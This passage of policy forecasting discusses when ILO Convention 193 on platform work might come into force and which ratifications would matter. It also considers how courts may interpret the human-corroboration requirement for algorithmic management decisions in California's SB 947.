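Convention 193 needs two ratifications to come into force, and none seems to have been registered by early December 2026. Unions in Mauritius met the country's labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report from BWI, the global federation of building workers' unions. The Domestic Workers Convention came into force about 27 months after it was adopted, and at that pace Convention 193 would start in about September 2028. Which countries ratify would be more informative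 than when the treaty starts, because countries that already regulate platforms would change little by joining. Ratification by a country with many platform workers and few rules would be better evidence that the treaty matters.

The first court ruling on human corroboration will probably come after the other developments predicted here. Only the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case under SB 947, and Amazon's appeal against its quota fines has gone more than two years without a published decision. European workers can sue on their own behalf, so a court there may rule on a similar question sooner.

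In California the issue will be whether a reviewer can corroborate the software's output by checking only the log the software used. The text seems to allow this, but corroborating a claim ordinarily means supporting it with other evidence. If a court accepts the same log, human review will protect workers little better than laws requiring notice of monitoring do. If it demands more, employers will have to hear the worker's side, as GM foremen have had to do since 1937.
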